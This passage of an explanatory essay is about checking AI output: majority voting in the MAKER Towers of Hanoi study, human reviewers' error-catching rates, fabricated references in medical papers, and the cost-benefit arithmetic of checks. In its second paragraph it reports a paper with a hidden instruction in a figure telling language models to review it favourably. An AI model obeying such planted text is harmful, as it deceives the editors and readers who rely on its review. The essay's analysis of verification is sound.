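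This makes a weak model a poor judge of a strong one, which is a problem at the frontier of research. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, when asked about one of the best-known results in the October release, called it "a serious hallucination". GPT-5.6 Sol may be right, but it is older than the model that wrote the proof, and nobody can tell from its verdict alone whether it found a mistake or failed to follow the argument.

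Unlike a calculator, a language model can also take instructions from the text it is checking. Retraction Watch describes a research paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, telling any language model to give it a good review. A journal published the paper and later retracted it.

### Asking the same model a million times

Asking the same model again is usually the weakest check, because it can't reveal a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time. But it can be enough if a task consists only of small, clear steps.

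*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models asked to write out the whole solution nearly always failed with more than about six disks.

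Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, for each move. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The software repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. The system, which they call MAKER, made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

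The formula behind the vote treats it as a race between the right answer and a single wrong one. If each reply is right with probability p and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of a perfect run.

| Lead required | Perfect run at 0.1% error per reply | Perfect run at 1% error per reply |
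|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 98.9% |

LeCun's formula gives the top row. Each one-vote increase in the required lead divides the error rate per move by about 1,000 in the middle column and 100 in the last column, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The model itself is no better at the puzzle than before, and it still writes one token at a time.

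The cost of voting depends heavily on how many moves each call makes. If each call made several moves, the votes would have to agree on the whole sequence, and long sequences are rarely entirely right. Under the paper's cost formula, at 99% accuracy per move, blocks of 100 moves would cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, and blocks of 1,000 about 23,000 times as much.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 sample steps, and it never got the same step wrong twice. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because if the model made about ten errors in each run, up to a quarter of errors could be repeatable without any repeats appearing. In the full run, when the software accepted long replies and tried to repair badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than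 expected if errors were independent. Discarding those replies reduced the number of such steps, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

If the model's most likely answer had been wrong on even one step, the run would have failed, and taking more votes would have made failure more certain.

Much ordinary work lacks the features that made the method succeed. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to find one. They knew in advance what counted as a step, and every step had one right answer, so the software could count votes by comparing text. They also knew the right moves, which let them measure the error rate on a sample before choosing a model and how large a lead in votes to require. A lawyer drafting a contract has to decide what the steps are. Two good versions of a clause will rarely match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they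 mean the same thing, and it could be wrong. If the plan for the contract is wrong, voting on each clause won't correct it.

Some office work is more like the puzzle. Copying figures from 100,000 invoices into a ledger, for example, divides naturally into small steps that each have one right answer, although if an invoice is smudged, every vote on it may be wrong.

### Human reviewers

When no program can check an answer, a person usually does the last check. In the experiments that Panko collected, people looking for errors in spreadsheets found about 60% of them. In everyday work, reviewers also skip checks.

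References in medical papers show how often people skip an easy check. Retraction Watch reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers.

| Period | Papers citing a paper that doesn't exist |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Looking up a title takes a minute, yet these references got past everyone who handled the papers before publication. The audit can't show how many false references reviewers caught or whether a language model invented each one that was published, although the sharpest rise in false references came as AI writing tools spread. Expertise doesn't prevent the problem, since three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial with 31 references, at least nine of which didn't exist or named the wrong journal or author.

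Research mathematics is harder to review because the reader has to understand the argument. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give models unpublished research problems. After the first round, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, a member of the team, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that checking the answers had been very difficult. The models made mistakes that no person who understood the terms would make, so a reviewer's sense of where to look for errors helped little. This supports the worry that supervisors will catch a smaller share of a model's errors than of a trainee's, though it is one team's experience and not a measurement.

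Some reviewers won't read the work at all. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American he would probably have deleted some of OpenAI's October manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting such manuscripts is a sensible way to save time, but it leaves their errors and any discoveries unexamined.

A reviewer may also find an error and then drop the objection after reading the model's reply. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, long explanations raised people's confidence in the model's answers, which suggests that a long, fluent defence could well have this effect. If a reviewer finds 60% of errors and drops a quarter of those objections, only 45% of the errors get corrected. If the reviewer also approves one answer in three without reading it, the figure falls to 30%.

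A second reviewer helps only to the extent that they work independently of the first. In a hypothetical example, one nurse gets 1% of doses wrong, and a second nurse recalculates each dose from the prescription and misses 10% of the errors. That leaves 0.1% of doses wrong. If the second nurse instead looks at the first nurse's figures, accepts half of the wrong ones because they seem plausible, and recalculates the rest with the same miss rate, 0.55% are wrong. The same applies to someone who reads a model's answer before forming their own view.

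### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

(1 − p) × loss × detection rate > cost of the check

A check is worth making if it costs less than the average loss it prevents, which is (1 − p) × the loss from a wrong answer × the detection rate. Here p is the probability that the answer is right, and the detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the check catches in time. Suppose an answer is 98% likely to be right, a wrong one loses $1,000, and a $10 check catches 80% of errors. The check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × $1,000 × 0.8 = $16, for a net saving of $6. If the answer were more than 98.75% likely to be right, the check would cost more than the average loss it prevents.

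With the reviewer who corrects only 45% of errors, the same check costs $10 and prevents a loss of only $9. A firm that assumes this reviewer corrects 80%, without measuring it, will pay for reviews that cost more than they save. False alarms reduce the benefit by another $0.98 if the check rejects 5% of right answers and redoing each one costs $20.

A further check is worth adding only if it costs less than the losses it prevents from the remaining errors. After the 80% check, 0.4% of answers are still wrong, so an equally effective, fully independent second check would prevent a loss of only $3.20. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap automatic checks and have people check what remains.

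By this rule, reviewers might reasonably skip checking references, but journals should still check them. If one paper in 277 cites something that doesn't exist, and checking a paper's whole reference list takes $20 of a person's time, finding one such paper costs about $5,500. With a program that checks each list for 10 cents, it would cost about $28.

Under this rule, even very reliable answers are worth checking when the stakes are high. In the drug dose example, where a wrong answer leads to a $50,000 loss, an answer that is 99.99% likely to be right still justifies a check that catches 80% of errors if the check costs less than $4, as a glance at a reference table would.

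Using many cooperating models to answer a question can be expensive. In one round of First Proof, a system of overlapping models got the best score, six or seven problems out of ten, but Scientific American reports that it sometimes cost almost $1,000 to run and still gave a wrong answer.

### A reliable model or a reliable system

Meyerson and colleagues compare their voting system to error correction in ordinary computers. Bits regularly get lost or flipped in memory and in transmission, and extra bits let the computer detect and repair these errors. People call the computer reliable based on how the whole machine performs, rather than each memory cell.

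By that standard, MAKER is reliable, although the model it uses, GPT-4.1-mini, is not. Without the voting, the model still gets about one move in 1,000 wrong. The claim that a model trained on text prediction can't be fully reliable may therefore be true of GPT-4.1-mini but not of MAKER, at least for this puzzle.

How much the model contributes to a system's reliability depends on the check. A program that sent random symbols to Lean and published only what Lean accepted would never publish a false theorem, but it would hardly ever publish a true one either. With a checker like Lean, all of the reliability comes from the checker, and the model's skill determines how many results the system produces and how much computation they take. MAKER has no checker that can identify the right move. The model was given the strategy, but everything else in the final answer came from the model, and voting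 worked only because the model was already right far more often than wrong on nearly every step. The model therefore seems to deserve some credit for that system's reliability.

The same ambiguity also favors people. Clients call an accountant reliable when the accountant uses a spreadsheet and has a colleague sign off the accounts. For a customer, only the error rate of the whole arrangement, with its checks, matters. A firm that builds on the model also needs to know the model's own error rate, because its customers will get that rate if the firm drops the checks to save money.
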